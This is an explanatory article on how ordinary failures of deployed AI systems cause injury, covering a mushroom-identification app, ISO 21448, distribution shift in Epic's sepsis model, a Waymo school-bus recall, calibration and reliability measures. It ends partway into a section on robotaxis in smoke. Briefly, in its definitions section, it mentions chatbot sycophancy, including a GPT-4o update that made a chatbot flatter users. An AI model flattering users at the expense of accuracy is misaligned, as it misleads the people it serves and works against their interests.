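# How ordinary failures of deployed AI systems cause physical and psychological injury

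## What counts as an injury from an ordinary AI failure

AI systems can injure people even when no one has attacked the systems or used them for a bad purpose. A driver-assistance system misreads the road, a diagnostic program misses a disease or a chatbot gives a wrong answer, and someone who relied on the system or was nearby is hurt. The injuries may be physical, such as fractures and poisonings, or psychological, such as a breakdown after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. The subject draws on product safety, road safety, medicine and the study of how people work with automation.

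The poisoning of William Hickman, a 55-year-old from Windham, Ohio, has most of the features of an injury from an ordinary AI failure. In 2022, he noticed some mushrooms while mowing his lawn. His family had foraged for generations, but instead of studying the species, he uploaded a photo to a plant-identification app, which identified them as "giant puffball", an edible kind. His wife, Tammy, felt uneasy about eating something from the yard but fried them anyway. They were poisonous, and Hickman nearly died. ABC7 Chicago's *Ohio man nearly dies after eating poisonous mushroom found on his lawn* reports the story, and *Using AI To Spot Edible Mushrooms Could Kill You*, a notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists, gives the year. The notice also mentions an Oregon family hospitalized in 2015 after trusting an app in the same way. Hickman was using the app for its intended purpose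 when it misidentified the mushrooms, and neither source mentions a hacker or a broken phone.

### Injury, hazard and two ways to fail

An injury is physical harm, or psychological harm ranging from serious distress to a diagnosable disorder. Losing money or a welfare benefit is also a harm, but it counts as an injury only if it makes the person ill. A hazard is a situation that could injure someone, whether or not it does. People who compile lists of AI accidents differ on whether an event must have caused harm to be included. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. It found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, requires actual harm. If a car brakes for no reason on an empty road and nobody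 is harmed, the event can therefore qualify for the database but not meet the OECD's definition.

Microsoft's *Types of harm*, a checklist for its product teams, begins with "risk of injury", which it divides into physical and "emotional or psychological" injury. The physical examples include a healthcare agent that misdiagnoses an illness, leading to unnecessary treatment, and an automatic door that fails to detect a wheelchair during an evacuation. The psychological examples include reliance on a chatbot for counselling instead of a trained professional, and a facial-recognition system that misidentifies someone in a police investigation. They also include fake intimate images and a former partner who controls someone's household devices remotely, but both of these require a person who means harm.

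The researcher Hilde Weerts adapted the checklist in her *List of Harms* and sorted it more cleanly. She kept two hazards that lead to injury under safety, "lacking accuracy" and "inadequate testing". Her example of inadequate testing is a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian while collecting data on public roads, because the system did not recognise someone crossing away from the usual place. She moved identity theft, which Microsoft counts as a psychological injury, to privacy under "adversarial use". Both lists include the misdiagnosis example, but Microsoft files it under overreliance and Weerts under lacking accuracy. I think both classifications fit the example, because the patient gets the needless treatment only if the system errs and a clinician then goes along with the error.

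Inaccuracy comes in two forms. In a capability failure, the system cannot do the task well enough even under the conditions it was built for. In a robustness failure, it does the task under usual conditions but fails when conditions change. A common cause is distribution shift, in which the cases a model meets in use differ from the data it was trained and tested on. The mushroom app looks like a capability failure because the clinical review *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* says that such apps in general are not accurate enough for safe real-world use, and warns that they create false reassurance. If the app had told puffballs from their poisonous lookalikes in clear photographs and failed only on blurred ones, it would have been a robustness failure.

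The distinction between capability and robustness failures is less firm than it sounds, because it depends on which conditions the maker had in mind. Engineers call these conditions the operating domain, meaning the places, weather, users and tasks for which a system is approved. If the domain includes fog, a car that cannot see in fog has a capability failure. If the domain covers only clear weather, the same car on a foggy road has a robustness failure, or its driver has used it outside its domain.

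### What "ordinary" leaves out

Both of Weerts's safety entries cite Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, who objected to a habit of thought they called the functionality assumption. Critics and regulators, they argued, debate whether AI is fair, explainable or open to abuse, and take for granted that it works. To show how often it does not, they went through a journalists' database of more than 800 cases and kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a product claimed to be AI or data-driven and its failure caused the reported harm. They grouped the failures into four families:

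- tasks that no system could do, such as reading criminality from a face;
- engineering failures, including missing safety features;
- failures that appear only after release, including poor robustness;
- false or inflated claims about what the product can do.

Many of the collected cases concern benefits, visas and jobs, and few involve bodily harm. The collection also began with what journalists had noticed, so it shows the variety of failures but is not a reliable guide to their frequency. The argument still applies to injury, because a product that does not work has few benefits to weigh against its dangers. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) later reprinted the classification in a discussion of general-purpose AI.

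*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), compiled by a group based at MIT, sorts 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications into 24 subdomains. Ordinary failures come under subdomain 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness", which covers systems that "fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions". It holds 9% of the risks, the largest share of any subdomain, though that share measures what authors write about rather than what happens to people. The AI Incident Database, which labels its reports automatically with the same scheme, also has more incidents under 7.3 than under any other subdomain. The repository lists four situations in which a system fails in this way. It may lack the skill, meet conditions its training did not prepare it for, or receive input disturbed by noise or odd changes, or its designers may have made a mistake or left out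 a safeguard.

Their scheme also helps separate ordinary failures from attacks on AI systems (subdomain 2.2), malicious use such as fraud and weapons (domain 4), and systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes (subdomain 7.1). The separation is not perfect. Slattery and colleagues include hostile inputs in 7.3 as one source of disturbance, and Raji and colleagues list adversarial attacks among their failures after release. Ordinary failures include those caused by rain on a camera lens but exclude those caused by hostile inputs, such as a sticker designed to fool the camera.

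Misuse can be part of an ordinary failure. A driver who dozes off behind a driver-assistance system is misusing it, and Hickman was perhaps misusing an app when he let it decide what he ate for dinner. Both lapses count because neither man meant any harm and a manufacturer could foresee what they did. The border with systems that have goals of their own also needs care. Slattery and colleagues include in 7.1 some behaviour that developers instil by accident during training. A chatbot that learned from users' approval, for example, may become sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. That can look like a goal, but it makes more sense to treat the result as an ordinary failure as long as the chatbot is doing its job badly and not working against people towards some end.

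### Danger with no broken part

Safety engineers traditionally look for faults, such as a cracked component, a short circuit or a bug. The ISO 26262 series of standards covers such faults in car electronics. But a car can follow its design exactly and still be dangerous, and in 2022 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a separate standard for that problem, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". ISO (2022) attributes this danger to a system's inability to perceive its surroundings correctly, a lack of robustness to changes in sensor input or environment, and unexpected decisions by an algorithm. ISO adds that these causes matter particularly where a system uses machine learning.

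ISO gives the example of an automatic emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. This is a false positive, the detection of something that is not there. Missing a real vehicle would be a false negative. The false positive can happen even when the camera is clean, the brakes are working and no part of the car needs replacing.

ISO traces the failure to a "functional insufficiency", which is either a gap in the specification or a limit of the technology. For example, the specification may omit an unusual road sign, leaving the system with no correct way to process it, or a sensor may have limited range. Either kind of insufficiency can go unnoticed for years until a triggering condition, the circumstance in use that exposes the weakness, makes the car behave hazardously. ISO distinguishes this hazardous behavior from harm, which also requires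 a situation where somebody can get hurt and a failure to bring it under control in time.

Another example from the standard illustrates that separation. A car steers and brakes for itself on the highway while the driver is supposed to watch, and a camera checks that the driver is watching. The harm ISO describes occurs only if some condition makes the car take a wrong path while the driver is inattentive, and another condition triggers a separate weakness in the camera system that stops it from detecting the inattention.

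The standard also includes a fallback, in which a system that cannot continue normally stops, hands over to a person or asks for help. Under ISO's definition, the fallback begins when a component fails or when someone or something detects the insufficiency or the dangerous behaviour. This is a serious limitation when a system mistakes a sign for a car, because the system cannot detect the mistake from its sensor readings.

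The ISO standard excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse but covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", much like the definition of "ordinary" above. It leaves software bugs to ISO 26262, whereas Slattery and colleagues count them under 7.3. ISO lists the standard for revision, and ISS, the Serbian standards body, shows a new working draft from July 2026.

### From trigger to injury

ISO wrote its vocabulary for road vehicles, but it also fits a mushroom app fairly well. An ordinary failure leads to injury in four steps. The standard's braking example covers only the first two, so the last two entries in its column are one plausible continuation.

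| Step | Mushroom app | Emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A poisonous mushroom resembles an edible one in a photograph | A road sign resembles a vehicle to the sensors |
| Error | The app returns "giant puffball" | The system registers a vehicle and brakes |
| Error not caught | Hickman eats the mushrooms | Neither driver reacts in time |
| Injury | Poisoning | Neck injury in a rear-end collision |

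A system may catch its own error if it is well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right, so that doubtful cases trigger the fallback. A person may catch the error unless automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong, gets in the way. Tammy Hickman's unease was such evidence. A separate safeguard may also catch the error. Raji and colleagues describe a Nest Labs smoke and carbon monoxide detector that users could silence with a wave of the hand. The company found in testing that the sensor could switch off unintentionally, and recalled the product in 2014. Because no sensor recognises a wave perfectly, Raji and colleagues saw the real defect as the lack of anything to stop an accidental wave from disabling the alarm.

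Putting a probability on each step gives the number of injuries to expect:

$$\text{expected injuries} = \text{uses} \times P(\text{trigger}) \times P(\text{error given trigger}) \times P(\text{not caught}) \times P(\text{injury if not caught})$$

This example uses invented rates, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A product is used 10 million times a year, and a trigger occurs in 1 use in 1,000, or 10,000 uses. The system errs in 1 in 10 of these, producing 1,000 errors. People or safeguards miss 1 error in 5, leaving 200, and 1 in 100 of those injures someone. The expected number of injuries is 2 a year.

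If people then grow complacent and miss 3 errors in 5, 600 errors get through and the expected number of injuries rises to 6, even though the model is as accurate as before. If the maker then halves the error rate to 1 in 20, the expected number falls to 3, which is still more than at the start. An improvement in accuracy can make a product more dangerous overall if it leads users to stop checking.

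Each probability in the formula has to describe only the cases that remain after the previous step. Fog can obscure the view of both a car's camera and its driver, so a "not caught" rate measured in sunshine would be far too low for failures caused by fog. The result is also an average. If injuries occur independently, a product with an expected 2 a year will have a year with none about one time in seven, so a year without injuries is weak evidence of safety. The formula also counts a bruise the same as a death. Microsoft's checklist covers severity as well as probability, and ISO defines risk as a combination of the two, so a full assessment would need to weight each injury by its severity.

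### Why psychological injury is harder to attribute

Rick Claypool, a researcher who appears in the notice from SEJ, felt ill after eating mushrooms he had correctly identified as honey mushrooms. He went to the emergency room, where doctors put his symptoms down to a panic attack and sent him home. One hospital visit was enough to rule out the mushrooms because they were physical things with a known effect on the body, but nobody can examine a conversation with a chatbot in that way.

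The first difficulty in attributing psychological injuries to a chatbot is prior illness. Many people become depressed or psychotic without ever using a chatbot, whereas hardly anyone gets mushroom poisoning without eating a mushroom. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and 1% of them would have a serious psychological crisis in a given year even without using it. That is 10,000 crises, and chance alone would typically move the figure by about 100 in either direction. If the chatbot caused 50 more, the increase would be too small to distinguish from chance. People in distress may also be more likely to seek out a chatbot, so its users could be unusually ill even if the product were harmless. Making an existing illness worse is still an injury, but showing it requires some idea of how the person would have fared otherwise.

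Delayed symptoms make it harder to attribute a psychological injury to an AI failure. A fracture is evident on the day of the crash, but post-traumatic stress may emerge months later, when a divorce or job loss could also explain it.

Some psychological injuries have a clear starting point, such as an arrest after a false facial match. Injuries from long conversations often don't. A wrong mushroom label is a single output at a known time, but a chatbot may send thousands of replies over several weeks, each defensible when read alone, while the user gets steadily worse. The four-step chain can still describe such a case, because ISO allows for triggers that build up gradually from several conditions. Such cases are harder to count. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to decide when a single AI incident begins and ends. For a chatbot, a "use" in the formula could be a message,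 a conversation or a person's whole history with the product, and the injury rate could differ a thousandfold depending on the choice.

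## Why a system that passed its tests can fail after release

A developer who tests a system before release gets an average over the cases in the test. Users bring a different mixture of cases, and the average can change even if the system doesn't. The error rate in the injury formula above is therefore less stable than a single number suggests. It depends on how often each type of case comes up and how badly the system handles it:

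$$\text{error in use} = \sum_i (\text{share of case type } i) \times (\text{error rate on case type } i)$$

Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of common cases and 20% of rare ones (these rates are invented). If rare cases make up 1% of the test, the total error rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 0.30%. If they make up 5% of cases in use, the total is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.1%. The error rate in use is nearly four times the rate in the test, even though the system handles each type of case as well as before. The share of errors caused by rare cases also rises, from two-thirds in the test to more than nine-tenths in use.

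The mix of cases a system handles can change after testing, which is a form of distribution shift. The test may also include too few cases of some type to give an error rate for it. Two systems can have the same overall error rate but very different rates for particular types of case, so the developer may unknowingly release the more dangerous one. An update can also change these rates after testing. Poor calibration makes these problems harder to notice because the system's stated confidence stays high while its errors increase.

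### A different mixture of cases

In the worked example only the shares changed, so a developer who had recorded errors by type could have predicted the new total by putting the new shares into the formula. Prediction is harder when the right answer for the same input changes. Suppose white, round mushrooms are nearly all edible in the region where an app's makers collected their photographs, but often poisonous where a user lives. The same photograph now needs a different label, so the old error rates no longer predict how often the app will be wrong, and the makers need new labelled photographs. Statisticians call a change in the inputs covariate shift and a change in the right answers concept shift.

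One of the best-documented examples of a model that did worse in new surroundings is a hospital model that predicts sepsis, an extreme response to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff. The trade publication Healthcare Innovation reported that Epic had developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

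Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model against their own hospital's records and published the results in June 2021. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reported that the study covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. According to NHLBI, the US heart, lung and blood institute, the researchers defined sepsis using federal diagnostic criteria. They excluded scores that arrived after a clinician had already intervened, because clinicians would learn nothing new from an alert at that point.

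Researchers evaluated Epic's sepsis prediction model using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC was 0.63. Epic's own fact sheet had given 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

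Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%, at the alert threshold the researchers examined. It still raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations. According to Patient Safety Solutions, a consultancy, only 12% of the alerts were correct.

Doctors may catch a case of sepsis that the model misses, so the more useful figure for a hospital is how many patients the model would have caught whom staff were slow to treat. That figure was 183, or 7% of those with sepsis. A statement defending the model, printed in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, claimed those 183 as a benefit because staff might otherwise have missed them. The data fit both this defence and the criticism of the model. The study measured a hazard and did not count patients injured because of a missed alert.

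It is also unclear how much of the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's came from distribution shift. Michigan's data came from a different hospital and different years than the development data, but Michigan also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not what matters to patients. The change in definition would presumably have caused some of the drop even if the patients had been identical.

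Later comparisons between hospitals are stronger evidence of shift. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of several hospitals, which found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or multiple illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across outside evaluations. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results for several Epic tools from 22 studies at 34 sites. TechTarget gives the review's average for the sepsis model as 0.65, close to the original Michigan result.

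The Covid-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients within weeks. Fierce Healthcare reported that sepsis alerts per day at 24 hospitals rose 43% in the three weeks after the first Covid case, while the number of patients fell 35%. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled (1.43 ÷ 0.65 = 2.2). The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

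This was clearly a change in the mix of patients, but it is weaker evidence that the model became less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, and the patients who remained were sicker. Healthcare IT News' *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows* quotes the researchers as saying this could explain why a larger proportion of patients set off alerts. They added that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short. Such a shift can therefore make an alarm unusable even if its accuracy hasn't fallen.

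### Cases the test barely contains

A developer can adjust test results for a change in the mix of cases only by knowing the error rate for each type, which is hard to measure for rare types. If 1% of the cases in a 1,000-case test are rare, the test contains about ten of them. A system that fails on 20% of rare cases has about a one in nine chance of getting all ten right (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), so the developer could see a perfect record on the cases that later cause most of the errors. If a type comes up once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 cases will probably contain none.

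Showing that a system handles rare cases reliably takes a lot of data. As a rule of thumb, a run of $n$ tests without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. To show that a system fails on less than 0.1% of cases of a given type, the developer needs to test about 3,000 of them without a failure. If that type makes up 1% of ordinary use, the developer would have to sample about 300,000 cases at random to find that many. Developers can search for rare cases deliberately instead, but only for the types they have thought of.

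Sometimes an evaluation leaves out hard cases on purpose. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, at four US health systems. Epic advised ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, because those scores varied too much. The researchers followed this advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, who made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system. This was reasonable for measuring how well the usable scores work, but a hospital that reads only the headline accuracy could easily miss that the model has no reliable score for these patients.

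A test that includes hard cases can still hide a system's weaker performance on them if it also includes many easy ones. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version of the sepsis model, without alerting staff, on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. Its overall AUROC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used in its training. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 0.3% of these involved sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis and the AUROC was 0.75. A patient with a sprained ankle is easy to distinguish from one with sepsis, so including many such patients raises the overall AUROC. Performance was also lower in units with sicker patients. For predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82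 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

### Equal scores, different models

Many different models can usually fit the same training data and reach the same test score. Arbitrary details of training, such as the random numbers that set a network's starting point, determine which one the developer gets. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. Suppose a second system fails on 0.28% of common cases and 2% of rare ones. If rare cases make up 1% of the test, its total error is 0.30%, the same as that of the system in the opening example. If they make up 5% of cases in use, the second system's error rises to 0.37%, while the original's rises to 1.1%. A developer who compares only the test totals can't tell which system will make three times as many errors in use.

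Alexander D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated the effect in the 2020 paper *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained the same image classifier repeatedly, changing only the random starting point. The resulting models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images but differed much more on distorted images, such as pixelated ones. Similarly, models for grading eye disease from retinal photographs performed alike on the standard test but performed differently on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data.

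Shortcut learning is one reason a model can score well on tests but fail after release. The model learns a pattern that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no lasting connection to it. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues reported that networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays could also identify, almost without error, which hospital system an X-ray came from. Pneumonia was much more common in one hospital's images than in another's, so recognising the hospital helped predict the diagnosis. This clue improves scores on test X-rays from the same hospitals but is useless at a new one. In three of five comparisons, the networks did worse on X-rays from outside hospitals.

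The first version of Epic's sepsis model may also have relied on a shortcut. Its inputs included antibiotics, which Wong and colleagues list among the possible reasons for its poor performance. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a prescription is a good predictor of a sepsis diagnosis. But a model that relies on the prescription raises the alarm after the doctor has acted. It can score well on a test that measures only whether it identifies patients who turn out to have sepsis, and still be of little use on the ward, where doctors need alerts about patients they don't yet suspect of having it.

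Testers can expose this kind of shortcut by removing the clue. Wong and colleagues did so for the second version by counting only scores produced before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a body-fluid culture. The AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. Dutta and colleagues found no drop when they cut the data off before blood cultures or antibiotics, but a large drop, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they cut it off before the first lactate test. The larger drop could mean that the model partly tracks doctors' suspicion. It could also occur because the cut-off changes which patients remain in the comparison.

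### An update that made an old rule dangerous

Developers also change systems after release, and an update that improves one behaviour can make another worse. Software engineers call this a regression. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made a chatbot flatter its users, is a well-known example. A recall by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows the mechanism more clearly.

Waymo designed its cars to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The rule is sensible in most traffic, since a robotaxi should move if it is in the way of a bus that is trying to pull out. Whether a car is in the way depends on what the other vehicle is about to do, so the rule relies on software that predicts the behaviour of other road users. On 20 August 2025, Waymo produced a release that changed how the software makes these predictions, and it deployed the release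 widely in mid-September. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights sometimes registered that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

This account comes from Waymo's own filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The rule was in place before August and had not caused the behaviour. The new prediction method might have looked like an improvement when tested alone. To catch the problem before release, Waymo would have had to test the two together, with a stopped school bus in the scene, and check that the car stayed still until the bus had finished its stop. This is a clear example of the danger ISO describes, in which no part is broken. Waymo noted that the sensors for detecting people kept working throughout,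 which should have lowered the chance of hitting a child but did not make it legal or safe to pass the bus.

Waymo later identified an event on 22 September as the first known case, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then went on before the stop arm had retracted. The same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel came out of a side street, stopped for a school bus, and then drove around its front and along its far side. It passed close to students who were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. It had no record of a crash or an injury. But Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

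In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the number of its cars passing school buses and found the cause. On 30 October, the company's Field Safety Committee decided to issue a hotfix, a correction outside the normal release schedule, which reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The corrected software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the issue, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a formal recall. The recall filing of 10 December covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had the new software by then. Waymo reported no collisions related to the behaviour and 12 traffic citations, issued between 25 September and 14 November.

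Those figures help explain why road testing might not have found the problem. At two million miles a week, two months of driving is roughly 17 million miles, or one citation per 1.4 million miles. A trial of 100,000 miles would be expected to produce less than a tenth of a citation. Citations undercount violations, and the school district in Austin, Texas, alone documented 19 violations, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). But even if the true rate was several times higher, a trial of that length would probably have missed the problem. A simulation aimed at stopped school buses would have had a much better chance of finding it.

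It is still unclear whether the hotfix worked. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a complaint, made after a car moved off with a student still in the road, that Waymo's software updates were not working as intended. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 on 6 November 2026 to examine whether Waymo's remedy was adequate in 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA said it did so because most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when the fix was supposed to be complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

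The later incidents show that the hotfix did not end the hazard, but the fact that most incidents came after it could still be compatible with a large improvement. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and almost twelve months passed between that date and the query. If the rate of incidents had stayed the same, about 85% of them would have come after the fix, so a bare majority would suggest that the rate fell. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped school bus before and after it. It also needs to know the causes, because a car can pass a bus for other reasons. In one passing on 12 January 2026, a human remote assistant wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

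### Confidence that stays high

A well-calibrated system would give some warning of these problems by reporting lower confidence on cases it handles badly. But a system can look well calibrated on average while its confidence is far too high on the cases that matter. Suppose the system in the opening example reports 99.7% confidence in every answer. In the test it is right 99.7% of the time, so it appears perfectly calibrated. On rare cases it is right only 80% of the time, but it still reports 99.7%. A fallback that takes over when confidence drops below 95% will never take over. When rare cases rise to 5% of use, overall accuracy slips to 98.9%, and a developer who compares this with the stated 99.7% sees a gap of less than one percentage point.

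The usual summary of calibration, the expected calibration error, has the same weakness. The evaluator groups cases by the system's stated confidence, compares the confidence in each group with the proportion of correct answers, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. For a risk score, the observed frequency of the illness replaces accuracy. Dutta and colleagues estimated a calibration error of 0.05 for the second version of Epic's sepsis model. Only 2.9% of the encounters involved sepsis, so a typical gap of five percentage points was larger than the average patient's risk. They also warned that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. A nurse who sees the number on a screen could understandably read it that way.

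The same score can also mean different things in different places. Wong and colleagues found that catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, even though each hospital system had tuned the model on its own patients. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and staff would have seen no sign of the problem on the screen. An update can cause the same problem at a single hospital, because the threshold staff chose for the old version may be wrong for the new one.

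Calibration is hardest to check on rare, unfamiliar cases, where it is most needed. An evaluator needs many such cases with known answers to find out whether 90% confidence means 90% accuracy on them. If the test contains only ten cases of a given type, or none, the model's stated confidence on that type has not been properly checked. Shortcuts make the problem worse, because a model that relies on a misleading clue can be most confident when that clue is present.

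### Do more capable models solve the problem?

If these faults come from weak models, better models should have fewer of them. Comparing two versions of the sepsis model tests this fairly directly. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at four health systems, covering 227,091 encounters. The second version raised the alerts while the first calculated its scores in the background. The second version is a more flexible type of model, does not share the first version's methodological flaws and can be tuned to each hospital.

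| Evaluation | Version | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2018–2019 | 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 1 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% (fixed) | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | 2 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, Mass General Brigham | 2 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

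Only the two middle rows compare the versions on the same patients at the same detection rate. The second version did better there at every site and on every measure, so it would be unfair to keep citing the 2021 result as a description of the current product. But because the comparison fixed the detection rate at 60%, the second version still missed 40% of cases, and roughly three-quarters or more of its alerts were false. Its accuracy also differed between hospitals. Neither team measured whether patients lived longer or suffered less harm as a result of the model.

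A weaker model can go on missing patients for years after its maker releases a better one, because some hospitals keep using it. As of August 2025, Epic counted 95 health-care organisations on the second version of its model, covering 731 hospitals, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

A general-purpose AI system that can do a task may not be able to do it nearly every time. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, assesses this by estimating "time horizons". It gives a model tasks, records how long each takes a skilled person, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR first estimated a 50% horizon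 of about 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released a few days before Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of 32 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a much longer 50% horizon, which is the figure that usually makes headlines. Its 80% horizon was slightly shorter, but the difference was too small to rank the two models on that measure.

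METR reported a 95% confidence interval of under 2 hours to over 20 for Claude's 50% horizon, because its task suite had too few long tasks for a precise estimate. It also cautioned that the tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with clear scoring, which makes them tidier than most real work, and that a horizon is not the length of time a model can safely run alone. METR has since revised its tasks and newer models have longer horizons, so these figures show the gap between 50% and 80% reliability, not the current limit of either. Even 80% is a very low standard where someone could get hurt. The common cases in the opening example succeed 99.9% of the time, and by the rule of thumb above, demonstrating that rate for one type of task would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

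Research on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, supports the same conclusion. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, from February 2026, Stephan Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability separately from average success. They tested whether an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task, handles small changes in the wording or the environment, predicts when it is likely to fail, and avoids severe failures. Across 14 models, they found that large gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. The study used only two benchmarks, which limits how far its findings generalize, and models have improved since, but the result makes it unsafe to infer reliability from a rising average success rate.

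People also give harder work to more capable models. Suppose a new version halves the error rate on rare, difficult cases from 20% to 10%, while the rate on easy cases stays at about 0.1%. If its users are impressed and let difficult cases rise from 1% to 5% of the work, the overall error rate doubles from 0.30% to about 0.60%.

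## Vehicles and robots that misread their surroundings

A self-driving car repeats the same steps many times a second. It senses its surroundings, classifies the objects it detects, tracks them, predicts where they will go, plans a path, and steers, brakes or accelerates to follow it. Engineers call this a control loop because each action changes what the sensors pick up next, and many robots use a shorter version. Each step relies on the output of the previous one, so an early error can make the car act wrongly even if every later step works as designed.

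Errors cost a moving car distance. A car travelling at speed $v$ that starts braking after a delay $t$ and then slows at a constant rate $a$ needs this much room to stop:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second, needs 29 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s², and every second of delay adds another 20 metres. If a pedestrian is 40 metres ahead and the car brakes at once, it stops about 11 metres short of her. If the software is one second late to detect that she is in the way, the car hits her at about 25 mph.

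### Sensing: a robotaxi in heavy smoke

Self-driving cars usually combine cameras with radar, which measures distance with radio waves, and lidar, which does so with laser light. Smoke hides objects from cameras and scatters lidar's light, while radar mostly passes through it. Smoke is also awkward to detect because a car can drive through it. The danger is driving into the fire on the other side or hitting the people fighting it.

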